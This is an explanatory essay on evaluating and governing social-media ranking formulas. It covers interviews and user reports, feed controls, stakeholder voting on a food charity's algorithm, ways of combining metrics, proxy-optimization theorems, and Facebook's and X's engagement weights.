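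The interviewers asked participants what the survey question meant, which content they had in mind, how they had decided on a rating, and whether it was easy to pick an answer. These questions correspond to the stages of answering a survey, so they help locate a misunderstanding. For example, someone might understand the wording but rate the whole feed instead of one video. Agreement on the main points of comprehension averaged 87.5%. Participants also distinguished the question from ones about interest and about time well spent with 87.5% accuracy.

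Interviewing eight people is enough to catch most confusing wording, according to survey research that Bakhshi and colleagues cite. But all eight of their interviewees lived in the United States, and Meta went on to ask the question in 18 countries. The team checked the translations by having them translated back, which is a weaker test than interviewing people in each language. A question that people understand is also not necessarily a good measure of value, since someone who watches videos compulsively could honestly answer "very likely".

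### Mozilla's reports of regretted videos

A reporting tool can reach thousands of people, compared with a handful for interviews. In 2019 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected stories from people who regretted what they had watched on YouTube and published 28 of the stories. It then built a browser extension to gather such reports in a standard form. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes the results.

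A volunteer who regretted a video clicked a button and could add a category, a comment and a severity rating. Mozilla also received information about the video and how the volunteer had reached it and, with the volunteer's permission, the trail of up to five YouTube pages that came before. Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could report any bad experience. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports.

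The best-known result is that 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. This figure alone is weak evidence about the algorithm. Tubefilter (2021) relays the journalist Casey Newton's objection that recommendations also account for most viewing time, and Mozilla itself cites a YouTube figure of at least 70%. Volunteers were also 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is a more useful result because it accounts for how much they watched. But people choose their own searches, so even a good recommender might produce more regrets than search does.

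Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos should not be on YouTube, or should not be recommended, under YouTube's own guidelines. The share may be low because many bad experiences involve no rule-breaking, as when a harmless video reaches the wrong person, or because volunteers reported a lot of videos they merely disliked. The category a volunteer picks isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but comments and follow-up interviews might be.

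Volunteer samples have other limits, most of which Mozilla acknowledges. People who install a tool for reporting bad videos are probably more critical of YouTube than most users, and a browser extension misses what people watch in the phone app. A few very active volunteers can also distort the totals. Mozilla excluded two who filed 231 and 109 reports, far more than the next highest count of 65. Regrets were 60% more frequent in countries where English is not a primary language, which could mean that YouTube moderates other languages less well or that different sorts of people volunteered there. The reports are good evidence that certain problems exist, but not of how common they are among YouTube's users.

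### Time and money

Talking to people takes little time by the standards of a large platform.

| Study | Participants | Total time in sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 8 platform users | About 4 hours |
| Smith and colleagues | 13 creators and dating-app users | 6 hours |
| Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues | 9 Kiva employees | 6 hours |
| Ferraro and colleagues | 9 musicians | 7 hours |
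| *Trust and Friction* | 23 Fediverse users | About 30 hours |

Smith and colleagues paid each participant $30, and the Kiva and Fediverse studies paid $20. Recruiting participants and transcribing and coding the interviews add to the cost, but a small team can do all of this work.

Collecting reports on a large scale takes more work. Mozilla built the extension and brought together experts, who spent three months developing categories. Then 41 research assistants took nine days to assess 1,141 reports, about a third of the total, and Mozilla gave them psychological support because of what they had to watch.

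Organisations that report harm continuously need continuous funding. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must prioritise reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", which are officially accredited organisations. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) draws on interviews with seven trusted flaggers and takes its title from a complaint about funding.

### Whether qualitative work reduces harm

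None of these studies shows that qualitative work reduced harm. No platform adopted the metrics from Smith's focus groups, the musicians' remedy was tested only in a simulation, and Kiva's dashboard of fairness indicators is still a plan. Mozilla hoped to learn whether people reported less often after their first report, but couldn't tell from its data.

Meta has come closest to testing whether interviews help improve a ranking, because it built a ranking model on the answers to its survey question and tested the model on live users. That experiment compared a new ranking with an old one, so any benefit can only be attributed to the new ranking as a whole. Nobody knows whether the question would have worked as well without the eight interviews. A more direct test would change the ranking to address a problem that only interviews had revealed, then measure that problem in an A/B test.

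Findings from interviews and user reports can be wasted when vivid cases crowd out common ones. Mozilla opens its report with a 13-year-old boy and argues that the alt-right recruited him partly because of YouTube's recommendations. Spam and scams were among the most frequently reported categories, but none of the nine videos that Mozilla describes alongside those figures is an example of either. A rare harm may still deserve attention first if it is severe enough, so a team needs to estimate both how common and how severe a problem is.

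Staff may also restate a concern as a metric the company already favors. When Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues asked Kiva employees for key indicators of fairness, one of the most popular choices was lender conversion, which one employee used to mean lenders becoming repeat users. The employees reasoned that more lending helps more borrowers. That is plausible, but conversion could also rise if the site showed only the most photogenic borrowers. No borrowers took part in the workshops, partly because reaching them across many languages was practically and ethically difficult.

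Other findings never reach the people who could act on them. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) notes that academics have proposed dozens of fairness metrics with too little guidance on choosing one, and that metrics can't help anyone while they exist only in papers. Inside a company, a finding without a number is easy to leave out of a launch test. Outside pressure may not help much. In December 2019, before it built the extension, Mozilla was already keeping a list of YouTube's dismissals of the problem. In 2021, it still described YouTube's response as inertia.

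Once a finding becomes a target, it is subject to Goodhart's law like any other metric. One dating-app user in Smith's groups feared that developers would meet the target and stop listening to anything else. Another pointed out that an app could pass a fairness test for a small group by making its members feel so unwelcome that they left. An operator that adopts a fairness metric of this kind should also track how many members of the group remain and interview some of those who have left.

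## Involving users and affected groups in setting the ranking's goals

The dating-app users and musicians in the previous section explained what they wanted from a ranking, but other people decided whether to build it. Thomas and Uminsky want affected people to help choose the metric itself. In practice, this can mean that an operator consults people and then makes its own decision, lets each user steer their own feed, or gives a group a binding say over the formula that ranks items for everyone. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) criticizes participatory AI for covering a broad range of practices without shared principles, so the label alone is a poor guide to who controls a ranking.

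### Controls and how many people use them

Most feeds already let users steer them in some ways, such as by muting a word, blocking an account or asking to see less of something. At the workshop behind the report by Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms said that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users use these controls. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

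An internal Meta document from 2021, later quoted in a court case, shows how much defaults affect the settings users end up with. When users had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. About a third of users were therefore willing to go without like counts, but very few hid them on their own, so low uptake of a setting is weak evidence that people are happy with the default. The other 65% presumably switched the counts back on, which suggests that people use a control if they can find it and dislike the default enough.

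Platforms can get more people to use controls over their recommendations by prompting them or by putting a button on every item. One platform increased use as much as tenfold this way, but if only 1% of users had been using the controls, a tenfold increase would still leave 90% on the default. The EU's legal duty to offer a feed without profiling also helps only people who switch to it.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature now lets users add or remove interests across the main feed, Reels and Explore (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*). Users still can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later in June 2026, Instagram began testing shortcuts for changing these settings while browsing (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*). The shortcuts may well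 lead more people to use the settings, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, objects that the tests ignore some of users' biggest requests. The operator still decides which preferences users can express through the controls, and someone who wants less hostility can't get it by removing a topic.

A control that few people use can still improve everyone's feed if the platform learns from it. On Facebook, negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner to predict what users would dislike, and used the predictions in its ranking. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. This is better evidence of reduced harm than exists for most controls, but users don't decide how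 Facebook uses their clicks.

### Feeds steered by wishes and values

Language models let users steer a feed in ordinary words. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, built such a tool for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. The user describes the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into an editable list of sources and of things to include or limit. The model then scores posts from 0 to 10 on how well they match these preferences and drops those that score 0. The user chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the order of the remaining posts.

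Fifteen people, all but one academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Fifteen of the feeds included instructions to filter something out, such as "outrage-farming content". Annotators judged that 70% of sampled posts were relevant to the user's instructions and that the tool should have excluded 7%. One participant liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would fill with similar ones.

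The main drawback was the effort required of participants. Four kept refining their feeds and found the work worthwhile, and five stopped once their feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. The participants were volunteers interested in feeds, so ordinary users would probably put in less work.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had users steer by values instead. They took 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a theory by the psychologist Schwartz. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and each value gets a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more):

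score = Σ (weightⱼ × strength of valueⱼ in the post)

A post with a strength of 6 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 6 − 1 = 5 for a user who weights caring at 1 and achievement at −0.5. The same post scores −6 + 2 = −4 for a user who weights caring at −1 and achievement at 1.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The team then reordered posts from each person's feed by one of that person's top values and showed the result beside X's version, without labels. Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one value, but only 61.5% if they had changed more than one. Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no correlation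 with X's (0.06). The sliders changed the feed a great deal, but users often couldn't tell that the change was the one they had asked for, which would make a broken control hard to notice.

Both projects tested whether a feed matched a request, but not whether it did less harm. Letting users steer their own feeds does little for third parties, because a user who enjoys attacks on other people can ask for more of them. It may also narrow what people see. One Bonsai user wanted trustworthy, neutral sources but no conservative outlets. Similarly, the feed built from stated preferences in the Twitter audit mainly lost tweets from the other political side. Other users' feed settings don't protect someone whose intimate pictures are circulating, so at least part of the ranking formula has to be decided collectively.

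### How a food charity's stakeholders built a ranking

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Dispatchers used to choose each recipient by hand, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many donors are. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had the people involved decide how much extra driving a fairer distribution is worth, since that question can't be settled with data. They recruited 23 participants from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, and worked with them for a year.

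1. The team chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate around the recipient and the number of weeks since its last donation.
2. Each participant saw 40–50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which should get the food. A model then estimated how much weight that person gave each factor.
3. Participants who continued also wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, and tested the rules on a few new pairs.
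4. Fifteen people compared their two models on new cases and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rules.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible recipients. With m recipients, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place 0. The points from all models are added up, a method called the Borda rule.
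6. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, along with how each group ranked them on average, and makes the final choice.

Participants also set each group's share of the votes. On average, they gave the staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

How the team asked people about their priorities affected the answers. When one employee chose between pairs of options, she emphasised travel time because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, but the rules she wrote favoured poor areas. She kept the model learned from her choices.

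The team ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate around the recipient | 18.3% | 21.6% |
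| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation on past data, the algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without lengthening trips. But the simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, and it can't separate the benefit of participation from the benefit of using any algorithm. Picking eligible recipients at random spread food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32. A better test would compare the participants' algorithm with one that the charity's staff had designed alone.

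The evidence that participation corrected mistaken assumptions is stronger. Staff had expected volunteers to care most about travel time, but some volunteers gave equal weight to recipients' needs. Staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations.

The charity's dispatchers now use a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of later work with Lee. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* explains that the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. The account mentions no stakeholder vote. Distance and time since the last donation are close to the two factors that staff weighted most in the original study, whereas the other groups gave most factors roughly equal weight. Food insecurity is not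 yet in the ranking because the data have geographical gaps, which is a reasonable excuse, but the tool looks more like the staff's formula than the collective one. A dispatcher praises the tool for spreading donations to underserved organisations but gives no figures.

### How the voting rule changes the ranking

In an invented example, a donation can go to pantry A, B or C, each scored out of 10 for closeness and need. A scores 10 for closeness and 2 for need, B scores 7 for both, and C scores 1 for closeness and 10 for need. The groups have the same vote shares as in the study, but their weights are made up.

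| Group | Votes | Weight on closeness | Weight on need | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 0.7 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 0.1 | 0.9 | C, B, A |
| Volunteers | 19 | 0.3 | 0.7 | C, B, A |
| Donors | 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | B, A, C |

For example, A scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 for the staff, B scores 7 and C scores 3.7. The same opinions give different results under different rules.

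| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count first choices only | A (46) | C (43) | B (11) |
| Borda rule | B (111) | A (103) | C (86) |
| Average the weights by vote share, then score once | B (7.0) | C (5.9) | A (5.7) |
| Count first choices, 25 votes per group | C (50) | A and B (25 each) | |

A wins on first choices because the staff are the largest bloc. B, which no group ranks last, wins under the Borda rule. Averaging the weights also puts B first but moves C above A, because the average reflects how strongly the recipient organisations care about need, while the Borda rule uses only the order of each group's ranking. If every group has the same number of votes, C wins on first choices.

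Whoever picks the rule can therefore decide who gets the food. In the study, participants set the vote shares but the researchers chose the Borda rule, and three participants said they had trouble thinking of an alternative. An operator could run past cases through several rules and show participants where the results differ before they settle on one.

### Who takes part and who gets overruled

The food charity's participants were volunteers who answered an email. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Nobody who ate the food took part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery process. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. Kiva's borrowers were absent from its workshops for similar reasons.

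Lee and colleagues planned to recruit minority participants and the recipients' clients directly in later work. Another option is a citizens' panel, whose members are drawn by lot, hear evidence and discuss it before deciding. Drawing lots reduces the bias toward people with time and enthusiasm, but a small group that suffers most of the harm would get few seats unless the organisers reserved some. Discussion may matter more for feeds than it did for the food charity, whose participants broadly agreed that poorer areas should come first. Lee and colleagues suggest that polarised groups may need public deliberation as well as a vote.

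Consultation can also be a formality. In 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the county's official documents and found that the "external stakeholders" it had consulted were mostly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, plus a family court judge. Researchers had documented the concerns of affected families by 2019, but no official document records the county considering or rejecting them.

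*Voices in the Loop* (2026) finds that documentation of participatory AI projects is uneven, and proposes a public database whose entries people can dispute and correct. For a ranking, the useful details are who took part, what they asked for, and what the operator did about each request. Such records would make it easier to notice when an operator ignores requests, but they can't force the operator to act. A group that wants real influence therefore needs a commitment from the operator before the process starts.

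Cost is a weaker objection for a small charity than for a large feed. The food study asked each participant for four or five sessions at $10 an hour. That is cheap compared with a year of researchers' time, but eight participants left after the first session or two. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may tire people out. A feed also faces technical limits, because it must respond almost at once and may have hundreds of terms, while the study's algorithm took five seconds per donation and used eight factors. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same kind of vote for AI systems assembled from many people's models, but its test systems were centrally controlled. A platform could more easily ask a group to vote in advance on a few important weights and leave the rest to engineers. Where everyone already accepts the metric,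 Lee and colleagues think an organisation can reasonably design the algorithm by itself.

The most serious problem is that a majority can vote for something that harms a minority. If 95% of users enjoy posts that humiliate the other 5%, those posts will win a fair vote. Giving the harmed group extra votes helps only if the other participants agree to it. Even in the friendly setting of the food charity, one volunteer saw that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less.

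Lee and colleagues suggest restricting votes to options that respect principles everyone can accept. For a feed, this could be a guardrail metric, such as a rule that reports of harassment must not rise in any group, whatever the vote. There is a good case for letting the people who receive the harassment set that limit.

### Users who act together uninvited

Users with no formal say in a ranking sometimes try to change it through their engagement. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to boost marginalised authors they believed the algorithm was suppressing. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (*Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommender platforms and found that 32 had engaged with content, or avoided engaging with it, to influence other people's feeds.

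In one mathematical model, majority users can help a recommender serve a minority with unusual tastes. The recommender fills gaps in a table of users and items using only the strongest patterns in the data. The minority's pattern may be too weak to be included, in which case the system recommends popular items to everyone. Suppose the cut-off is a strength of 5 and the minority's pattern has a strength of 4. Majority users can help by engaging with a niche item until the pattern's strength passes 5. If they engage with it too much, the system treats them as fans of the niche item and their own recommendations get worse.

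Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers log books. They added niche books to the records of 80% of the users who mainly liked the 30 most popular young-adult books. A recommender trained on the altered data gave the targeted niche readers much better suggestions, with little loss of overall accuracy. This supports the idea that mainstream readers can improve recommendations for niche readers by changing their own records, but a real campaign would rarely recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

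In the model, a platform that maximises engagement also gains from such a campaign, because the participants engage more than they otherwise would. A successful protest may therefore give the operator little reason to change its formula. The same tactic works for people with worse motives. Twitter users have reported tweets in order to benefit their own accounts or causes, and Cunningham and colleagues note that some platforms cap the influence of such signals. A cap on coordinated engagement would also hinder a campaign for marginalised authors, because both kinds of campaign produce similar bursts of activity.

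## Combining several metrics in the ranking formula

An operator needs a rule for when a feed's metrics conflict, regardless of who chooses them. For example, a post might get many comments even though few readers would call it worth their time.

### Four ways to combine metrics

A weighted sum, like the one X uses, is quick to compute and lets a high score on one metric offset a low score on another, so a post that few people comment on can still rank well if readers value it. The drawback is that enough predicted comments can offset low scores on almost any other metric.

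A minimum threshold drops every post that falls below a set level on one metric, and the formula ranks the rest. High engagement can't make up for falling below the threshold, so thresholds suit content that an operator considers unacceptable rather than undesirable. But a threshold of 0.5 treats predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 differently even though the model is rarely that accurate, and a strict threshold may leave too few posts to fill a feed.

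Guardrail metrics apply to a change in the whole system. An operator might launch a new formula only if it raises the main metric and reports of harassment rise by no more than 0.1%. This requires only a count for each group in the A/B test, not a prediction for each post. But twenty launches that each use the full 0.1% would raise harassment reports by about 2%. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users, so operators need to check guardrails by subgroup.

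The operator can also test several formulas and plot the results, for instance with retention on one axis and survey answers on the other. A formula is on the frontier if no other formula does better on one metric without doing worse on another. The operator can discard all the others without deciding which metric matters more. Choosing among the formulas that remain does require that judgement, but the plot shows how much of one metric would be lost by improving another. The main disadvantage is that finding the frontier can take many tests.

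### A worked example

Suppose a model makes these predictions for three posts. The last column is the probability that the user would say the post was worth their time.

| Post | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

With a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on comments, A scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.20, B scores 0.55 and C scores 0.25. The operator then adds the survey prediction with its own weight.

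| Survey weight | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.05 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.95 | 1.85 | B, C, A |
| 4 | 2.40 | 3.35 | 3.45 | C, B, A |

A weight of 1 does not change the order. B passes A at w = 1.625, where 0.55 + 0.70w = 1.20 + 0.30w, and C passes A at w = 1.9, so A drops from first place to last between those weights. An operator that tried only a weight of 1 might wrongly conclude that survey answers make no difference.

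A threshold of 0.5 on the survey prediction removes A at any weight. B then comes first unless the survey weight is above 3.

Weighted sums can also fail to rank a reasonable compromise first. If B's survey prediction were 0.60 instead of 0.70, neither A nor C would beat it on both engagement and the survey, so B would still be on the frontier. But no survey weight would put B first, because it would need a weight above 2.17 to beat A and below 1.5 to beat C. Removing items with survey predictions below 0.5 and ranking the rest by engagement alone would put B first.

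### What happens to the things a formula omits

All of these methods work only on metrics the operator has. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the theorem on incomplete objectives that came up in the first section. They make the following assumptions:

- The state of the world consists of a number of attributes, and people value more of each.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.
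- The system's objective covers some of the attributes but not all, and rises with each one it covers.
- The system keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't go.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. For example, if a feed's objective omits content diversity and diversity is still above its minimum, the system could raise the objective by reducing diversity slightly and giving the freed space to something that earns more clicks. The process therefore had not converged.

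This need not be disastrous, since the omitted attributes might not matter much. The main theorem gives a condition under which it is. Roughly, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Steadily diminishing returns to every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet this condition. If it holds and the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimisation eventually brings total value below any given level.

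Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The formula includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose, with invented starting values, that these two start at 2, the other two start at 6, and none can fall below 0. The total is 16. Optimising the formula raises the total at first, and it could reach its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the formula's score can still rise, and it peaks when revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

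Adding diversity to the formula raises the final total to 17.3, but well-being still falls to 0. Adding a second measure of engagement instead would not have helped diversity or well-being. More metrics therefore help only if they cover something the formula left out. *Building less-flawed metrics* makes a similar point about schools, where judging results half on reading and half on arithmetic gives science, art and sport a weight of zero, so even a crude measure of a neglected subject can be an improvement.

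Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the theorem's condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may be high enough to prevent any loss. In Neth's example with two attributes, optimising for one of them lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if both start at 3, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's simpler condition is that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that losing it completely would leave things worse than at the start, whatever else improved. If this holds, full optimisation must end below the starting point.

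Neth's version is more useful to an operator, who can ask whether any gain in engagement would make up for a complete loss of, for example, users' safety. Neither version includes a time scale. Real feeds never reach full optimisation, partly because engineers keep changing the formula, so these results are a better guide to the direction of the danger than to its size.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. Guardrails approximate this, but only for things the operator measures. The second is to keep updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, which works as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change things too quickly for people to react. Neth objects that finding out what matters most would require measuring everything,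 in which case nobody would need a proxy. Neth's fallback is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse overall. Its guarantee is weaker, but an operator could carry it out.

A formula can also go wrong by rewarding something that is only a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model in which a system that gets even a small reward for an intermediate step may stay at that step forever instead of going on to the goal. Comments are arguably such a step, since people value them mostly for the relationships they support.

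### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook gave comments a large weight in 2018. In late 2017, its users had begun commenting on, liking and resharing posts less, according to internal documents obtained by CNN Business and described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. That December, the company planned a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave points to different kinds of interaction. *Bringing People Closer Together*, by Facebook's head of News Feed (Mosseri, 2018), publicly explained the change in terms of relationships and announced that the feed would favour posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people.

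The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported Facebook's point values from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Facebook had already given reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like in 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee who warned that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones and lead to spam and abuse.

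Publishers soon noticed a change. BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti complained to Facebook about the success of a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying." It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals struggled. A 2019 report that Nieman Lab (2021) summarises found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. By April 2019, researchers inside Facebook also suspected a problem, according to a news story carried by Canal Meio.

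Most of this evidence is only suggestive. Peretti had a commercial interest in the feed, and counts of angry reactions don't show how much is due to the formula rather than the news. But the mechanism is plausible, the employee had predicted it, and it fits the audit of Twitter, in which ranking by engagement increased anger.

Facebook's experiments found little effect on users in either direction. Compared with a holdout group, MSI raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Even in large samples, it had little or no significant effect on whether users thought the feed was relevant or showed people important to them, although connecting people was its stated aim. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. If half of them were in the holdout group, the survey would normally detect an average difference of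 about 0.02 SD, so a large average effect is unlikely. Sensitivity would be lower with a smaller holdout group. The survey also couldn't detect harm that reached both groups, for example if publishers everywhere had started writing angrier posts.

A Facebook spokesperson later defended the formula, saying that the company had tested several versions before launch and continually updated the formula in response to research and users' feedback. One update, in 2021, removed all the weight given to predicted comments and shares for civic posts (those about politics and public affairs). Two other platforms at the workshop behind the report by Cunningham and colleagues also rank civic and health content differently from other content. The Twitter audit's result on political tweets supports this approach.

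### Making a formula harder to game

BuzzFeed's experience shows how quickly a weight in the ranking formula becomes an incentive. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* describes several ways to make metrics harder to exploit. Most of its examples concern schools and workplaces, but the strategies also apply to feeds.

| Strategy | Possible use in a feed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification: measure different parts of the goal | Track comments, survey answers and mutes | Each metric needs its own protection against gaming |
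| Aggregation: combine measures that pull in different directions | Put all of them into one score | Harder to see which part has failed |
| Secrecy | Keep the weights private | Less trust, and people gradually infer the weights |
| Randomisation | Vary the weights between groups of users | Some users get worse weights, and it can seem unfair |
| Choosing the metric afterwards | Decide how to calculate creators' bonuses at the end of the month | Late feedback, and room for favouritism |
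| Human judgement | Have raters review a sample of top posts | Expensive, and people can try to please the raters |
| Limiting maximisation | Count predicted comments only up to a cap | No reason to improve beyond the cap |

Combining several metrics doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. For example, a network of fake accounts can produce comments as easily as likes.

Limiting maximisation fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result best, because in their model the damage comes from optimising the proxy too far. In the worked example, capping the comment term at 0.5 reduces A's engagement score from 1.20 to 0.70, so B passes A at a survey weight of 0.375 instead of 1.625. But limits can also become targets. After regulators capped the duty hours of flight crews, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A product team could similarly try to use all of the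 0.1% that a guardrail allows.

Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people will exploit a metric before they adopt it. This takes little effort. The Facebook employee in effect did it for the reaction weights, but the company used them anyway, so someone involved in the exercise needs the authority to delay a launch. Manheim supports these strategies with reasoning and cases rather than experiments, and nobody has shown how much any of them would reduce harm on a feed.

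### X's weights in 2026

On 13 August 2026, X added the working weights of its "For You" feed to its public code, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). The weights have changed several times since. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude, gives these figures for early December.

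| Predicted action | Weight | Value in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 1 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 | 28 |
| Share by private message or copied link | 20 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | −79 |

The penalty for "not interested" was −43.2 in August and grew in four steps. A bigger number isn't necessarily a harsher penalty, because only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. If a copied link was already worth 20 in August, Antipov's ratio implies that a like was worth 0.5 and the penalty equalled 86 likes. In that case, the penalty would later have become slightly milder relative to a like.

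X's large weight on shares carries some risk. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that heavily reshared posts tend to be of lower quality, especially when they spread through long chains of shares. Sending a link to one friend may be a better sign of value than reposting it to everyone, but we can't tell that from X's weights alone.

The code also contains a defence against gaming. X's spam check labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and a labelled post is supposed to get no points for predicted replies. Similar labels cover shares and clicks. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is active, though he thinks it probably is. Unlike a lower reply weight, this approach doesn't reduce the reward for ordinary conversation, but it relies on software to tell a sincere question from bait. Another rule, which X has written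 but not switched on, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes.

### Why weights are hard to set

Large weights on rare actions make a formula sensitive to small errors. Under X's December weights, a hypothetical post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a share and a 0.3% chance of a "not interested" would score 0.071 + 0.200 − 0.167 = 0.104. If the model instead predicted a 0.5% chance of a "not interested", an error of only 0.2 percentage points, the score would fall to −0.008.

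The right size of each weight is uncertain too. Many platforms want to know which weights maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for working this out. Experiments have to be large and long, so an operator can try only a few of the possible combinations. Testing every combination of just two weights for each of the fifteen actions X predicts would take 32,768 versions of the feed. Estimates from records of ordinary use are more precise but biased. People who comment a lot may also return often because they like the platform, in which case getting others to comment would not increase retention.

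Gaming makes any estimate outdated. Publishers adjust to the current weights, so the data describe behaviour under a formula the operator is about to replace. Platforms also change their weights often. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, soon after Twitter released its code in 2023, that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the ratio in the figures in the first section. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions that Twitter had already updated the file once, which may explain the difference.

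Better data would not settle disagreements over values. With a comment weight of 10 and a survey weight of 2, one extra percentage point of comments counts as much as five extra points of "worth my time". Somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is fair, and a publisher, a regular commenter and the target of an angry thread will probably disagree. The weights that are best for retention may also be bad for some of these people. Workshop participants thought that actions that take effort, such as long comments, were especially good signs that users would return, but people also write long comments when they are furious.

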